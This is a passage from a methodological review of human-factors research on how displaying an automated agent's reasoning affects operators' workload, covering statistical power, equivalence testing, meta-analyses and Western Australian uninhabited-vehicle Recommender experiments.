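The conclusion fits the studies of proposals best, since none of them found a change in workload by questionnaire, secondary task or eye tracking. It is less secure for supervision, where most results were favourable but one study found the only increase in workload ratings among the 17. "Usually without added workload" would describe the supervision results better.

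Only one of the six monitoring studies measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them. One reason for the lack of data is that people who only watch an agent make no decisions for an experimenter to score. They may also have little reason to study an explanation. In a presentation on maritime autonomy, DNV (2023) said that transparency has little effect when the operator has no means of control. If workload does not rise in such a task, people may simply have glanced at the extra information and ignored it.

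The authors add that the benefits depend on "adequate display design", and there is some evidence for this. The nuclear crews gained from information within their normal displays, but did worse at noticing and checking events when it appeared on separate screens. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), a later experiment, found lower workload and faster correct decisions at high transparency. It attributes these results to its use of icons and graphics, where earlier experiments had mostly used text.

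The proviso can make the conclusion hard to disprove, because a defender of transparency can always blame poor design when a display raises workload. It is informative only if people can recognise an adequate design before they see the workload scores. Van de Merwe and colleagues take a step towards this by suggesting that designers follow the stages in which people handle information. For example, a ship's collision-avoidance system could mark the objects it has detected, label what they are, show which ones pose a risk and then highlight the best way round them. The researchers say that the suitability of this scheme needs further study.

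### Why a count of significant results can mislead

The review's conclusion on workload rests on a vote count, so experiments too small to detect a rise count as evidence against one. An experiment's statistical power, the chance that it detects a real effect, can be low. Suppose that a fuller display raises NASA-TLX workload ratings by 4.5 points on average, and that the changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points. The effect size is then 4.5/15 = 0.3, which is between small and medium by convention.

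An experimenter tests 30 people with both displays and calculates their average change. The standard error, which is the typical distance between this average and the true value of 4.5, is 15/√30 = 2.7 points. With 30 people, the average has to be at least 2.045 standard errors from zero to count as significant. That is 5.6 points, which is more than the true rise. The experiment will therefore detect the rise only when the measured average happens to reach 5.6, which occurs about 35 percent of the time. In the other 65 percent, the experimenter reports that workload did not differ significantly.

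Power depends on the number of participants and on whether each of them uses both displays:

| Participants | Design | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone uses both displays | 14% |
| 30 | Everyone uses both displays | 35% |
| 90 | Everyone uses both displays | 80% |
| 30 | Half use each display | 12% |
| 176 | Half use each display | 51% |

In the last two rows, the standard deviation is for the ratings, not for changes in ratings, because no participant has a change to measure. The smallest and largest samples in the table, 10 and 176, are also the smallest and largest in the review. Even with 176 participants, researchers would have had only a 50% chance of detecting this increase in workload if they had split the sample between two displays.

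More studies do not solve the problem if reviewers only count how many found a rise. Out of 100 experiments like the one with 30 people, about 35 would find the rise and 65 would not. A reviewer who went with the majority would conclude that transparency does not raise workload, even though it did in every experiment. With 1,000 experiments, the proportions would be the same and the reviewer would be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

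The review's null results are therefore weak evidence that transparency doesn't raise workload. The same is true of the null result in van de Merwe's later experiment with 34 ship navigators, part of his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. He found effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on workload. The first two findings are encouraging, but 34 people is a small sample for ruling out a modest increase in workload.

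Low power cannot explain the falls in workload, however. If every fuller display raised workload by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with 30 people would almost never find a significant fall, yet four papers in the review report one, although two of them are closely related. Unless something else went wrong in those experiments, transparency does not always raise workload. The results suggest that it adds work in some tasks and removes it in others, and that many experiments were too small to show which. Concluding that transparency has "no effect" would hide this variation even if every study had been large.

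### What an equivalence test would add

Researchers can use an equivalence test to check directly whether transparency has no important effect on workload. Before collecting data, they decide how large a difference would matter, and then they test whether the results rule out a difference that large. If they choose 5 points on the NASA-TLX, they can claim equivalence when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. If they are concerned only about an increase, only the upper limit has to be below +5.

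Suppose that two experiments both find an average rise of 1 point, again with a standard deviation of 15:

| Participants | 90% confidence interval | Significant rise? | Rise of 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −3.7 to 5.7 | No | No |
| 100 | −1.5 to 3.5 | No | Yes |

The larger experiment is good evidence that the display adds little workload. The smaller one is inconclusive, since the true effect could be a useful reduction or a meaningful increase. Van de Merwe and colleagues mark every study without a detected effect with the same horizontal arrow, so their vote count does not distinguish between these two kinds of result.

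The 5-point threshold is a judgment that depends on the job. Five points is about an eighth of the gap between the easy and hard versions of the laboratory multitasking test, and many designers would accept that much extra workload in return for better decisions. A lower threshold might suit a control room whose operators are already near their limit. Researchers have to state and defend such a threshold to run an equivalence test. If they report only "no significant difference", readers are left to assume that any undetected increase in workload is harmless.

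### The authors' reason for not pooling

Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They recommend caution about the smaller studies and explain that uneven statistical reporting "prohibited a more rigorous quantitative comparison". Some papers gave p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals, while others gave few statistics or none. The studies also used workload measures that differed in sensitivity.

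Incomplete reporting is a good reason not to pool all 17 studies, since a meta-analysis of only the well-reported ones may give a biased answer, but it does not make the vote count more reliable. The review could still have listed effect sizes and confidence intervals for the papers that provided them, which would have shown readers how large an increase in workload each experiment could have missed. Differences between questionnaires are less of an obstacle, because effect sizes put results from different scales into the same units.

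Pooling experiments can detect an effect that most of them miss individually. If ten experiments with 30 people each found an average rise of 4.5 points, the standard error would fall by a factor of √10, from about 2.7 points for a single experiment to about 0.87 for the combined estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from 2.8 to 6.2 points, which excludes zero, even if only three or four of the ten had reported a significant rise.

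## The statistical meta-analyses of 2023 and after

In July 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis, attempting the pooling that van de Merwe and colleagues had avoided. They counted as transparency any information that helps a user understand what automation is doing and why. They compared conditions in which experimenters introduced or increased such information with conditions that had less of it.

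### The pooled effects

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives several of the pooled effects. A positive number means that the outcome rose with transparency:

| Outcome | Overall | Routine tasks | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
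| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The fall in errors is large by the usual convention. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that the meta-analysis also found a medium-sized gain in speed and better situation awareness. In the Army's route-planning experiments, by contrast, people had decided much more slowly with fuller displays. On average across the studies in the meta-analysis, people seem to have saved more time than they spent reading.

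The figures for dependence, which means using the automation or following its advice, are less reassuring. Dependence rose about four times as much when the automation failed as in routine tasks. Following wrong advice more often should lead to more errors, yet errors fell when the automation failed too. One possible explanation is that the two figures come from different experiments, since few experiments measure everything.

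Greater dependence could also hide an increase in workload. A meta-analysis could find no average rise partly because some operators, like the airline pilots in the Norwegian review, were checking less.

Sargent and colleagues analysed workload as one of their outcomes, but the summaries by Short and by Pharmer and colleagues omit it. Other researchers have cited the meta-analysis, along with the narrative reviews, to support the view that transparency can improve accuracy without adding time or perceived workload. The strength of the workload claim depends on how precise the pooled estimate is.

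### How many studies, and of what

Accounts differ on the size of the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, in her talk *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, gives 81 studies. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, give 89 experiments. But fewer than fifty entries in the meta-analysis's reference list have the star that marks an included study.

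The numbers most likely differ because some are counts of papers and others are counts of results. A paper can report several experiments, as Skraaning and Jamieson did with three in the nuclear control room, and an experiment with three displays allows more than one comparison. Fewer than fifty papers could easily yield 80 or 90 results at roughly two each. This doesn't explain why one count is 81 and the other 89, but the difference is small enough to come from how each reader treated papers with several experiments.

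The distinction matters because results from the same paper are not independent. If 20 people each use low-, medium- and high-transparency displays, the comparisons of low with medium and low with high share the same low-transparency scores. If those scores happen to be unusually poor, higher transparency looks better in both comparisons. A meta-analyst who enters them as separate studies counts that chance result twice and gets a margin of error that is too narrow.

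The starred studies also vary widely, covering driving displays, art recommendation, user training and the control of military vehicles. A person browsing recommended paintings has no deadline and can ignore an explanation at no risk. A driver who reads one has to look away from the road. Training takes place before the task, so it adds nothing to the screen during it.

An average over such studies depends on how many of each kind researchers happened to run. Ten more experiments with art recommenders would shift it without any change in the effect on operators of military vehicles. Designers of displays for those operators need to know how much the effect varies and what it varies with.

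Sargent and colleagues distinguished several forms of transparency. According to Pharmer and colleagues, these include showing the raw data behind the advice, giving the automation's confidence in its accuracy, and instructing people about the algorithm. Experiments by Pharmer and colleagues suggest that the form matters. Participants used an aid called Caskade to steer a ship away from collisions, and it gave the right direction in 28 of 32 cases. In one experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the maritime rules of the road into account. They followed its advice more, and steered more safely, than participants in an earlier study. In the second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence alongside each recommendation brought no benefit.

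The first comparison is weaker than the second because the researchers had also changed the algorithm since the earlier study. A meta-analyst would still enter both experiments under "transparency", although only the confidence ratings gave participants more to read while a collision was approaching.

Short found that the same form of transparency can have different effects. Participants decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow, and some of them saw the raw data behind the forecast. In the first experiment, with 208 participants, the data matched the forecast even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, with 163, the data could reveal that the algorithm had miscalculated. Showing the data made people rely less on the forecast in the second experiment, the opposite of what we would expect from the pooled figure of 0.45. Relying less on the forecast is a sensible response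 to evidence of an error, but participants still missed too many errors to be more accurate than the forecast itself.

### The Toronto experiment on maintenance

Rajabiyazdi began with theory. In 2020, she and Greg Jamieson reviewed models of "seeing-into" transparency, which shows an operator what the machine is doing. In her 2023 thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*, she moved on to experiments and statistics.

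One experiment concerned maintenance, where engineers use sensor readings to decide whether to replace a part now, expect to replace it later or leave it alone. Rajabiyazdi and her colleagues built a simulated workstation around public data from a hydraulic system, with a machine-learning model that predicted the condition of the system's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The model combined many decision trees, each of which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests on the readings. The researchers limited the number and depth of the trees so that people could follow the reasoning.

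Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged which of three states a component was in, with a model's prediction to help them. They saw the model's rationale as a graph of how much each reading had contributed to the prediction, as a set of decision rules, or as both. Every student worked with all the versions, in varying order. The researchers found no evidence that the rationale improved the students' reliance on the model, their trust in it, their performance or the workload they reported.

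The explanations did not detectably reduce workload. The result is only weak evidence against a modest increase, because an experiment in which 24 people use every display has less than a one in three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The students had engineering training but no experience of this system, and an engineer who knew the pump might have checked the rules more quickly.

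### Why Rajabiyazdi objected to averaging everything

For her meta-analysis, Rajabiyazdi screened 660 articles on seeing-into transparency and 629 more from reference lists. To be included, an experiment had to be a randomised controlled trial in which people faced some uncertainty and risk, and the way it disclosed information about the automation had to fit one of her planned comparisons. She included 46 experiments, of which 38 measured trust, 30 task performance, 24 workload and 12 situation awareness. A later slide in the talk gives 20 experiments for workload, perhaps because four did not report usable results.

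She did not think reviewers could simply average these experiments. One slide reads "Transparency is a mess", and on the next she asks whether reviewers are comparing "apples to bananas". One experimenter might add the agent's reasoning to a bare recommendation, while another might add uncertainty to a display that already contains the reasoning. Both would call their conditions low and high transparency. If the first change lowered workload by 0.4 standard deviations and the second raised it by 0.4, the average would be zero, which would be wrong for both displays.

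A pooled average could still help a regulator decide whether to require explanations in many kinds of system, because it estimates their overall effect on operator workload. But the regulator would also want to know whether operators became overloaded in some of those systems. The objection to pooling is therefore strongest when a meta-analysis reports an average without any measure of how much the effects vary.

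Rajabiyazdi sorted the experiments by how many types of information they added to the display, with separate comparisons for one, two, and more than two. This removes some of the confusion about what "high transparency" means, but much of it remains because the sorting doesn't account for which types were added. An experiment that adds the agent's status and one that adds its uncertainty can both fall into the first group. The difference can matter. In the Army's convoy experiment, a single ambiguous item, the age of a report, was enough to undo the benefit of the agent's reasoning.

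In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi says of one analysis of ten studies that "we cannot conclude that, on average, transparency intervention improves task performance" in comparable studies. At the time of the talk, she had pooled results only for task performance, not for workload, trust or situation awareness, so nobody had yet averaged the results of the 24 experiments on workload.

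The ten studies were also too few to show where transparency helps. Splitting them by how many things participants had to do left groups of two, two and six studies. Splitting them by the skill participants needed left groups of one, eight and one, and a single study can't show whether its result is typical.

### The random-effects model

Rajabiyazdi converted each study's result into an effect size, using its design, sample size and F statistic (a standard test of the difference between conditions). She pooled the effect sizes with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. A fixed-effect model assumes that the true effect is the same in every study. Haag (2025), who pooled experiments on explanations from AI systems, rejected that assumption because the tasks, experimental set-ups and participants varied too much.

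The random-effects model describes the effect measured in study i as

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average true effect across all comparable systems. uᵢ is how far this study's true effect differs from that average because of its display, task or participants. eᵢ is sampling error, which arises because the study tested only some people. Its variance, vᵢ, shrinks as studies get larger. The variance of uᵢ is written τ² (tau squared), and larger studies do not reduce it. This real variation between studies is called heterogeneity.

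To estimate the average, the analyst gives each study a weight and divides by the total:

wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²)

estimate of μ = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

standard error (SE) = 1/√Σwᵢ

When τ² is zero, precise studies get most of the weight in the average. A large τ² gives small studies nearly as much weight as big ones, because even a very precise study covers only one of many possible systems.

Two intervals follow from these quantities, and they answer different questions. The 95 percent confidence interval concerns the average:

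estimate ± 1.96 × SE

The 95 percent prediction interval concerns the true effect in one new system of the same general kind:

estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The multiplier t comes from a standard table and depends on the number of studies. It is 2.31 for ten studies. The prediction interval includes τ² because the effect in a new system will differ from the average. Rajabiyazdi recommends this interval to anyone who wants to know what adding transparency to a new system will do.

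### An invented example for workload

Suppose that ten experiments compare workload at low and high transparency, and that each has a sampling variance of 0.04. These are their invented effect sizes, where positive numbers mean more workload at high transparency:

−0.60, −0.45, −0.35, −0.20, −0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60

The ten numbers add up to 0.20, so their average is 0.02. Their variance is 0.174. Sampling error accounts for 0.04 of this, which leaves 0.134 for τ². About 77 percent of the variance therefore comes from real differences between systems, a share that meta-analysts call I². The square root of τ², 0.37, is the standard deviation of the true effects across systems.

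The standard error is √(0.174/10) = 0.13. The table compares these results with what the analyst would have found if the average had been the same but the true effect had not varied at all:

| | Effects vary between systems | Same effect in every system |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| τ | 0.37 | 0 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.24 to 0.28 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| 95% prediction interval | −0.88 to 0.92 | −0.13 to 0.17 |

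An abstract could truthfully report "no significant effect of transparency on workload" in both cases. In the right-hand column, a designer can add the explanations without much concern. In the left-hand column, workload on the new system could plausibly rise or fall a lot. If workload ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points on the NASA-TLX, the prediction interval for that column runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 14. Workload would rise by more than 0.3 standard deviations in roughly 22 percent of systems and fall by more than 0.3 in roughly 19 percent.

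With 24 studies that varied to the same degree, the margin around the average would shrink from 0.26 to 0.17, but the prediction interval would still extend 0.78 on either side. Pooling the 24 workload experiments in Rajabiyazdi's collection might therefore give a precise average without allowing a designer to predict whether a particular system will raise or lower workload. To narrow the prediction interval, researchers have to find out what distinguishes the systems that raise workload from those that lower it, and then analyse the groups separately.

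The real literature probably looks more like the left-hand column. The Norwegian review's vote count included significant changes in workload in both directions, as theory predicts. But nobody seems to have published an estimate of τ for workload, so the width of the real prediction interval is unknown.

Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". A wide prediction interval would support this better than the lack of a significant average in ten studies, because it would show that a benefit in one system is a poor guide to the next. TorCHI, the Toronto human-computer interaction group that hosted her talk, makes this case in its announcement, writing that variations in how designers implement transparency have led to contradictory results even in similar settings. The lack of a significant average would not establish that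 transparency fails to generalise, because ten studies may be too few to detect a benefit. It also does not contradict the large fall in errors that Sargent and colleagues found in a much bigger and looser collection.

### Publication bias

A meta-analyst can pool only the results that researchers report. Publication bias arises when some results are more likely to be published than others. In the earlier invented example, a fuller display raised workload by 4.5 points, but an experiment with 30 people had to measure a rise of about 5.6 points for the rise to be statistically significant. If journals published only the significant results, the average published rise would be about 7.4 points. A meta-analysis of those papers would give a precise estimate that was too high.

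The bias could also run in the other direction. Many of these experimenters were testing displays that they or their colleagues had designed, so a rise in workload would have been unwelcome, while a finding of no difference would let them claim better decisions without added workload. One paper in the Norwegian review left out its workload results. The omission may be innocent, but it keeps those results out of every later average.

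One common check for publication bias compares small studies with large ones. A small study has to find a big effect to reach statistical significance, so if the small studies show much bigger effects than the large ones, other small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. The check needs at least about ten studies to work. Rajabiyazdi lists incomplete and selective reporting among the limitations of her work, and had not yet tested for publication bias or rated the quality of the studies.

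### Pooled estimates since 2024

Recent meta-analyses have focused more on explanations from AI decision aids, which are similar to transparent displays. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) pooled results on task performance rather than workload. Explained AI advice improved performance, but no more than the AI's predictions alone did.

The contrast shows how much the result depends on what is being compared. When people who get advice with an explanation do better than people who get no help, most of the gain may come from the advice. Workload results would have the same problem, because a decision aid might save its user so much effort that the task feels easier even if the explanation adds work. Only a comparison with unexplained advice can isolate the workload that the explanation adds.

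In the related literature on driving automation, *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partially automated and manual driving. This result concerns the effect of automating part of the driving, not of explaining what the car is doing. No comparable estimate for transparency, drawn from several laboratories, appears to have been published since the work of Sargent and colleagues.

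Results from individual experiments with AI explanations still conflict. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) concerns Bayesian optimisation, in which a computer searches for good settings by choosing which combination to try next. Participants worked first without explanations and then with them. Overall NASA-TLX scores did not rise significantly, and ratings of mental demand and effort fell. For those who saw the explanation as a set of rules, mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 (just under 0.2 standard deviations) and effort from 60.8 to 54.5. Because the explanations came second, practice may explain part of the fall.

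*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) instead increased the detail of the explanations in an aid for breast cancer care, starting from no explanation. It concludes that short, clear and relevant explanations have the most potential to reduce mental load, while overly detailed ones can take extra effort to process. Averaging the two experiments would combine explanations that clinicians could absorb at a glance with explanations they had to work through. Researchers can avoid much of this mixing by pooling only experiments that share a task, as a laboratory in Western Australia has done.

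## The Western Australian experiments on one uninhabited-vehicle task

Shayne Loft and his colleagues at the University of Western Australia have published at least nine papers on the vehicle-selection task with the Recommender. Most used nearly the same displays, so their results are much easier to compare than results from experiments on different tasks. Loft's team designed the displays with the Defence Science and Technology Group, the agency where Bhaskara worked. One of the agency's aims, according to a project sheet, is to find out which information about an agent operators need, how much of it they need, and how to present it.

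### One mission at low and high transparency

Lower scores are better for travel time, discoverability and fuel use. The correct choice is the vehicle with the better scores on the factors that have the larger combined weight.

In an invented example mission, rain on vehicle 1's path adds 10 to its travel time, and fog on vehicle 2's path lowers its discoverability by 4. Two other symbols on the map lie off both paths, so they do not matter.

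| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40% | 30 + 10 = 40 | 36 | Vehicle 2 |
| Discoverability | 40% | 42 | 50 − 4 = 46 | Vehicle 1 |
| Fuel use | 20% | 60 | 55 | Vehicle 2 |

Vehicle 2 is the right choice because it is better on quantities that carry 60 percent of the weight. But if the Recommender does not account for the rain, it gives vehicle 1 a travel time of 30. Vehicle 1 is then better on quantities that carry 80 percent of the weight, and the Recommender proposes it as Plan A.

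To check Plan A at low transparency, the operator has to make both corrections and add up the weights unaided. This is slow, but an operator who does it correctly will choose vehicle 2 without needing to know what the Recommender got wrong.

At high transparency, the graph shows travel times of 30 and 36, with a green border around vehicle 1's bar. The table labels vehicle 1 "better" on travel time and discoverability. An operator who trusts these displays only has to add 40 and 40 to see why the Recommender chose vehicle 1. That operator will wrongly accept vehicle 1 unless they notice that the graph has no rain symbol.

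The high-transparency display therefore saves the most work for operators who accept the Recommender's figures without checking them. These operators choose the right vehicle whenever the advice is correct, which was 80 percent of the time in the 2025 version of the task. Operators could not simply reject Plan A whenever they saw a mistake, because in a tenth of the missions with correct advice the Recommender also made errors that were too small to change which vehicle was better.

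### The first experiments found no change in workload

Accounts of the first experiment (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) conflict. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues report that transparency made decisions more accurate. But according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people at higher transparency were more inclined to agree with the Recommender, rejected less of its incorrect advice and were worse at telling correct advice from incorrect. This later, less favourable summary carries some weight because Loft co-authored both it and the experiment. The two accounts could both be true if most of the advice was correct, since accepting more of it would then lead to more right decisions even as people became less discerning.

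Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, measured how often participants checked the advice with a calculator, which cost them money each time. The researchers also varied how much participants stood to lose from a wrong decision.

Participants used the calculator less at higher transparency, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload was no different. When more money was at stake, participants checked more often, rejected more of the incorrect advice and reported higher workload. Higher stakes also slowed their decisions, but not at the higher level of transparency.

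People may have used the calculator less because the fuller display already gave them the same information, not because they were careless. The unchanged workload suggests that reading the display took about as much effort as the checks it replaced. However, a different group used each display, and a comparison between groups can easily miss a modest difference in workload.

### A partial explanation was harder work than a full one

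The clearest increase in workload on this task came from a display that showed the Recommender's results but not how it calculated them. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared this display, which it calls medium transparency, with a high-transparency display. Both showed the score that the Recommender had calculated for each vehicle on each quantity. Only the high-transparency display showed which conditions the Recommender had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

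The 193 participants were students and local residents, and each completed 120 missions. They had to choose a vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The researchers assigned them to medium or high transparency, and to a Recommender that was reliable on either 65 or 90 percent of missions.

Workload on the NASA-TLX averaged 57.6 at medium transparency and 53.0 at high, a fall of 4.6 points (95 percent confidence interval about 0.4 to 8.8, calculated from the reported standard deviations). Correct decisions took 18.0 seconds at medium transparency and 13.5 at high. When the advice was correct, participants both accepted it and correctly judged the information 88 percent of the time at medium transparency and 94 percent at high.

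The extra detail probably helped because a final score alone takes a lot of work to check. If the graph gives a travel time of 40, an operator has to find the original score and redo the sum to tell whether the Recommender included the rain. If the graph also shows a rain symbol and "+10", the operator only has to compare these with the map.

This experiment could not show how either display compares with a bare recommendation. For that, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students no added information, the medium display or the high one. All the students worked through 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without, which separated the effect of the information from that of the advice. These are the averages over both sets of missions:

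| | No added information | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

The medium-transparency display raised workload by 8 points and decision time by nearly 6 seconds. With the high-transparency display, both were close to their levels with no added information. The paper's abstract says that increased information "led to faster decisions, lower perceived workload", but this is true only of the step from medium to high transparency.

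Gegoff and colleagues compared medium with high transparency, and the two together with no added information, but did not test each level separately against none. The reported means and standard deviations give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.5 to 13.5 points for the rise in workload from none to medium, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The interval for the difference between none and high runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 7. The experiment therefore does not show whether high transparency reduces workload or slightly increases it compared with none.

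The comparison with no added information is also flawed, because students with either of the fuller displays had to judge after every mission whether the information was accurate, while the others watched a three-second countdown. Some of the 8 points could come from this extra duty rather than the display. The duty cannot explain the difference between the medium and high groups, since both had it.

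Added information helped students choose the right vehicle only when it came with a recommendation. With a recommendation, students who had either of the fuller displays chose correctly on 91 percent of missions, half a standard deviation better than students without a fuller display. When students had to choose without a recommendation, the added information raised workload by 0.44 standard deviations and did not significantly improve accuracy, so showing the agent's calculations alone would not have been worthwhile in this task.

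### Two experiments with a small saving

The group has also tested whether other kinds of information strengthen the effect of transparency. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students completed 100 missions at low transparency and 100 at high, with a Recommender that was right 75 percent of the time. About half the students also saw a label showing whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice.

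The students rated their workload lower at high transparency, by 0.16 standard deviations without the confidence labels and 0.20 with them. These differences are small: on the NASA-TLX, with a standard deviation of 15 points, they would be 2.4 and 3 points. The experiment could detect them because every student used both displays and gave 200 ratings. High transparency also sped up correct decisions by 0.42 standard deviations in the group without labels, but the gain in the group with labels was not significant. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or workload.

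The other experiment, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), by Monica Tatasciore and Loft, added feedback about trust. Participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. High transparency again improved accuracy, decision time and workload ratings, but the feedback did not improve accuracy.

### What the pooled experiments show

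In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues reported two new experiments and pooled them with four earlier ones. All six compared low with high transparency. The two new experiments also included a block of missions in which participants could choose the transparency level.

In Experiment 1, 73 students had 6 seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, and low- and high-transparency missions came in random order. The students accepted 88 percent of the correct advice at low transparency and 92 percent at high, but they were no faster at high transparency and no better overall at telling correct advice from incorrect. In Experiment 2, the researchers dropped the study period and had 88 other students use each display in a separate block of 50 missions, as in their earlier work. The students again accepted more of the correct advice at high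 transparency, and their correct decisions were faster by 0.27 standard deviations.

The researchers pooled the differences with a random-effects model. They had to leave some experiments out for particular outcomes:

| Outcome | Experiments | Left out | High compared with low transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 6 | None | More |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 6 | None | No significant difference |
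| Telling correct from incorrect advice | 6 | None | Better |
| Bias toward agreeing | 6 | None | Stronger |
| Time for a correct decision | 5 | The time-pressure experiment | Faster |
| Perceived workload | 5 | Experiment 1 | Lower |
| Trust and usability | 5 | Experiment 1 | Higher |

The time-pressure experiment could not contribute decision times because the researchers had manipulated the time available. Experiment 1 could not contribute workload ratings because participants gave a single rating for the block in which the two displays alternated.

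The fall in workload is statistically significant, but Tatasciore and colleagues plot it on a chart without discussing its size. The best available guide to its size is the reduction of 0.16 to 0.20 standard deviations in the confidence experiment. A reduction that small might matter over a long shift, but few operators would notice it on a single decision.

A vote count of the same experiments would not have shown this fall in workload. The four earlier experiments are almost certainly the one on confidence, the one on trust feedback, Tatasciore and Loft's experiment in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, and a 2023 experiment that added a second task. Workload fell significantly in the first two but not in the other two. In Experiment 2, the overall test of workload just missed significance (p = 0.050). The tally would therefore be three experiments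 with no significant difference and two with a fall.

The pooled analysis seems to leave out the two least favourable experiments. All four earlier experiments in it found that high transparency made people better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Neither Bhaskara and colleagues nor Loft and colleagues found this in 2021, so their experiments cannot be among the four. Both experiments used earlier versions of the task, which may be a good reason to exclude them. Including them would probably have reduced the apparent benefit to accuracy. It would probably also have reduced the pooled fall in workload, since neither experiment found an effect on workload.

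Even so, the pooled result is good evidence that this full explanation does not raise workload on average in this task. The result does not cover the medium display, which none of the six experiments included.

### Less arithmetic or less checking?

The display could reduce the operator's work by doing the arithmetic. But workload could also fall because operators check the advice less, which would be risky, particularly with a Recommender that is wrong a fifth of the time.

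The stronger bias toward agreeing may look like proof that people checked less, but it follows partly from how the researchers calculate it. They use two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept and F the share of incorrect advice that they accept. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Then

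sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that people distinguish correct from incorrect advice better. A more negative c means that they lean more toward agreeing. The next table uses the acceptance rates from Experiment 1 and an invented rejection rate of 70 percent for both displays, which makes F 30 percent:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
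| Correct advice accepted | 88% | 92% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.70 | 1.93 |
| Bias (c) | −0.33 | −0.44 |

People here accept more of the correct advice and reject just as much of the incorrect advice. The measured bias still grows, because they agree more often overall. If they had become more willing to agree but no better at judging the advice, the share of incorrect advice they rejected would have dropped from 70 to about 62 percent. The pooled results resemble the table, so the display must have given participants some useful information.

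However, the evidence on rejections is less precise than the evidence on acceptances. With 50 missions per display and a Recommender that is right 80 percent of the time, each participant sees 40 correct recommendations and only 10 incorrect ones per display. A modest change in rejections could easily go undetected.

The best evidence for a real reduction in effort comes from the two experiments that required participants to check the information. In the one by Gegoff and colleagues, the information was inaccurate on 35 percent of missions, so a student who always answered "accurate" would have been right 65 percent of the time. The students were right about 93 percent of the time, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the medium and high-transparency displays. Students with the high-transparency display decided 4 seconds faster and rated their workload 6 points lower than those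 with the medium one. They checked about as well with less effort, as we would expect if the display did some of the arithmetic.

But other results suggest that people do less checking when they can. Participants in the 2021 experiment paid for the calculator less often at higher transparency. The results for the confidence labels also show that relying on the advice makes the task feel easier. When the Recommender was "highly" rather than "somewhat" confident, students decided faster, reported less workload and rejected less of the incorrect advice. Only the label on the display differed, so the display was not doing any more of the arithmetic for them. Part of the difference may be because "somewhat confident" advice was wrong more often, and working out that advice is wrong may take more effort.

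*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also suggests that participants may have checked less. At high transparency, they rejected 76 percent of the incorrect advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65 percent from the more reliable one. It would be reasonable to look less closely at a display that is nearly always right. This difference does not show that reduced checking caused the lower workload. If it had, the benefit of high transparency should have been larger with the more reliable Recommender, but the experiment found no sign of this.

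Both explanations have some support. The display saved effort for people who had to check its information, and at least some people who could skip the checks did. None of the experiments recorded where participants looked, so they cannot show how much each explanation accounts for the lower workload. The trust-feedback experiment suggests that reminding people to check is not enough to help them catch more mistakes.

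### The benefits took practice to appear

The speed advantage appeared only late in Experiment 2. Each student completed three blocks of 50 missions, in one of six orders. Tatasciore and colleagues compared students using the high-transparency display with students using the low-transparency display in the same block. In the first block, the two groups did not differ in speed or accuracy. In the last block, students with high transparency made correct decisions faster (d = 0.66), accepted correct advice more often (d = 0.63) and discriminated better between correct and incorrect advice (d = 0.60).

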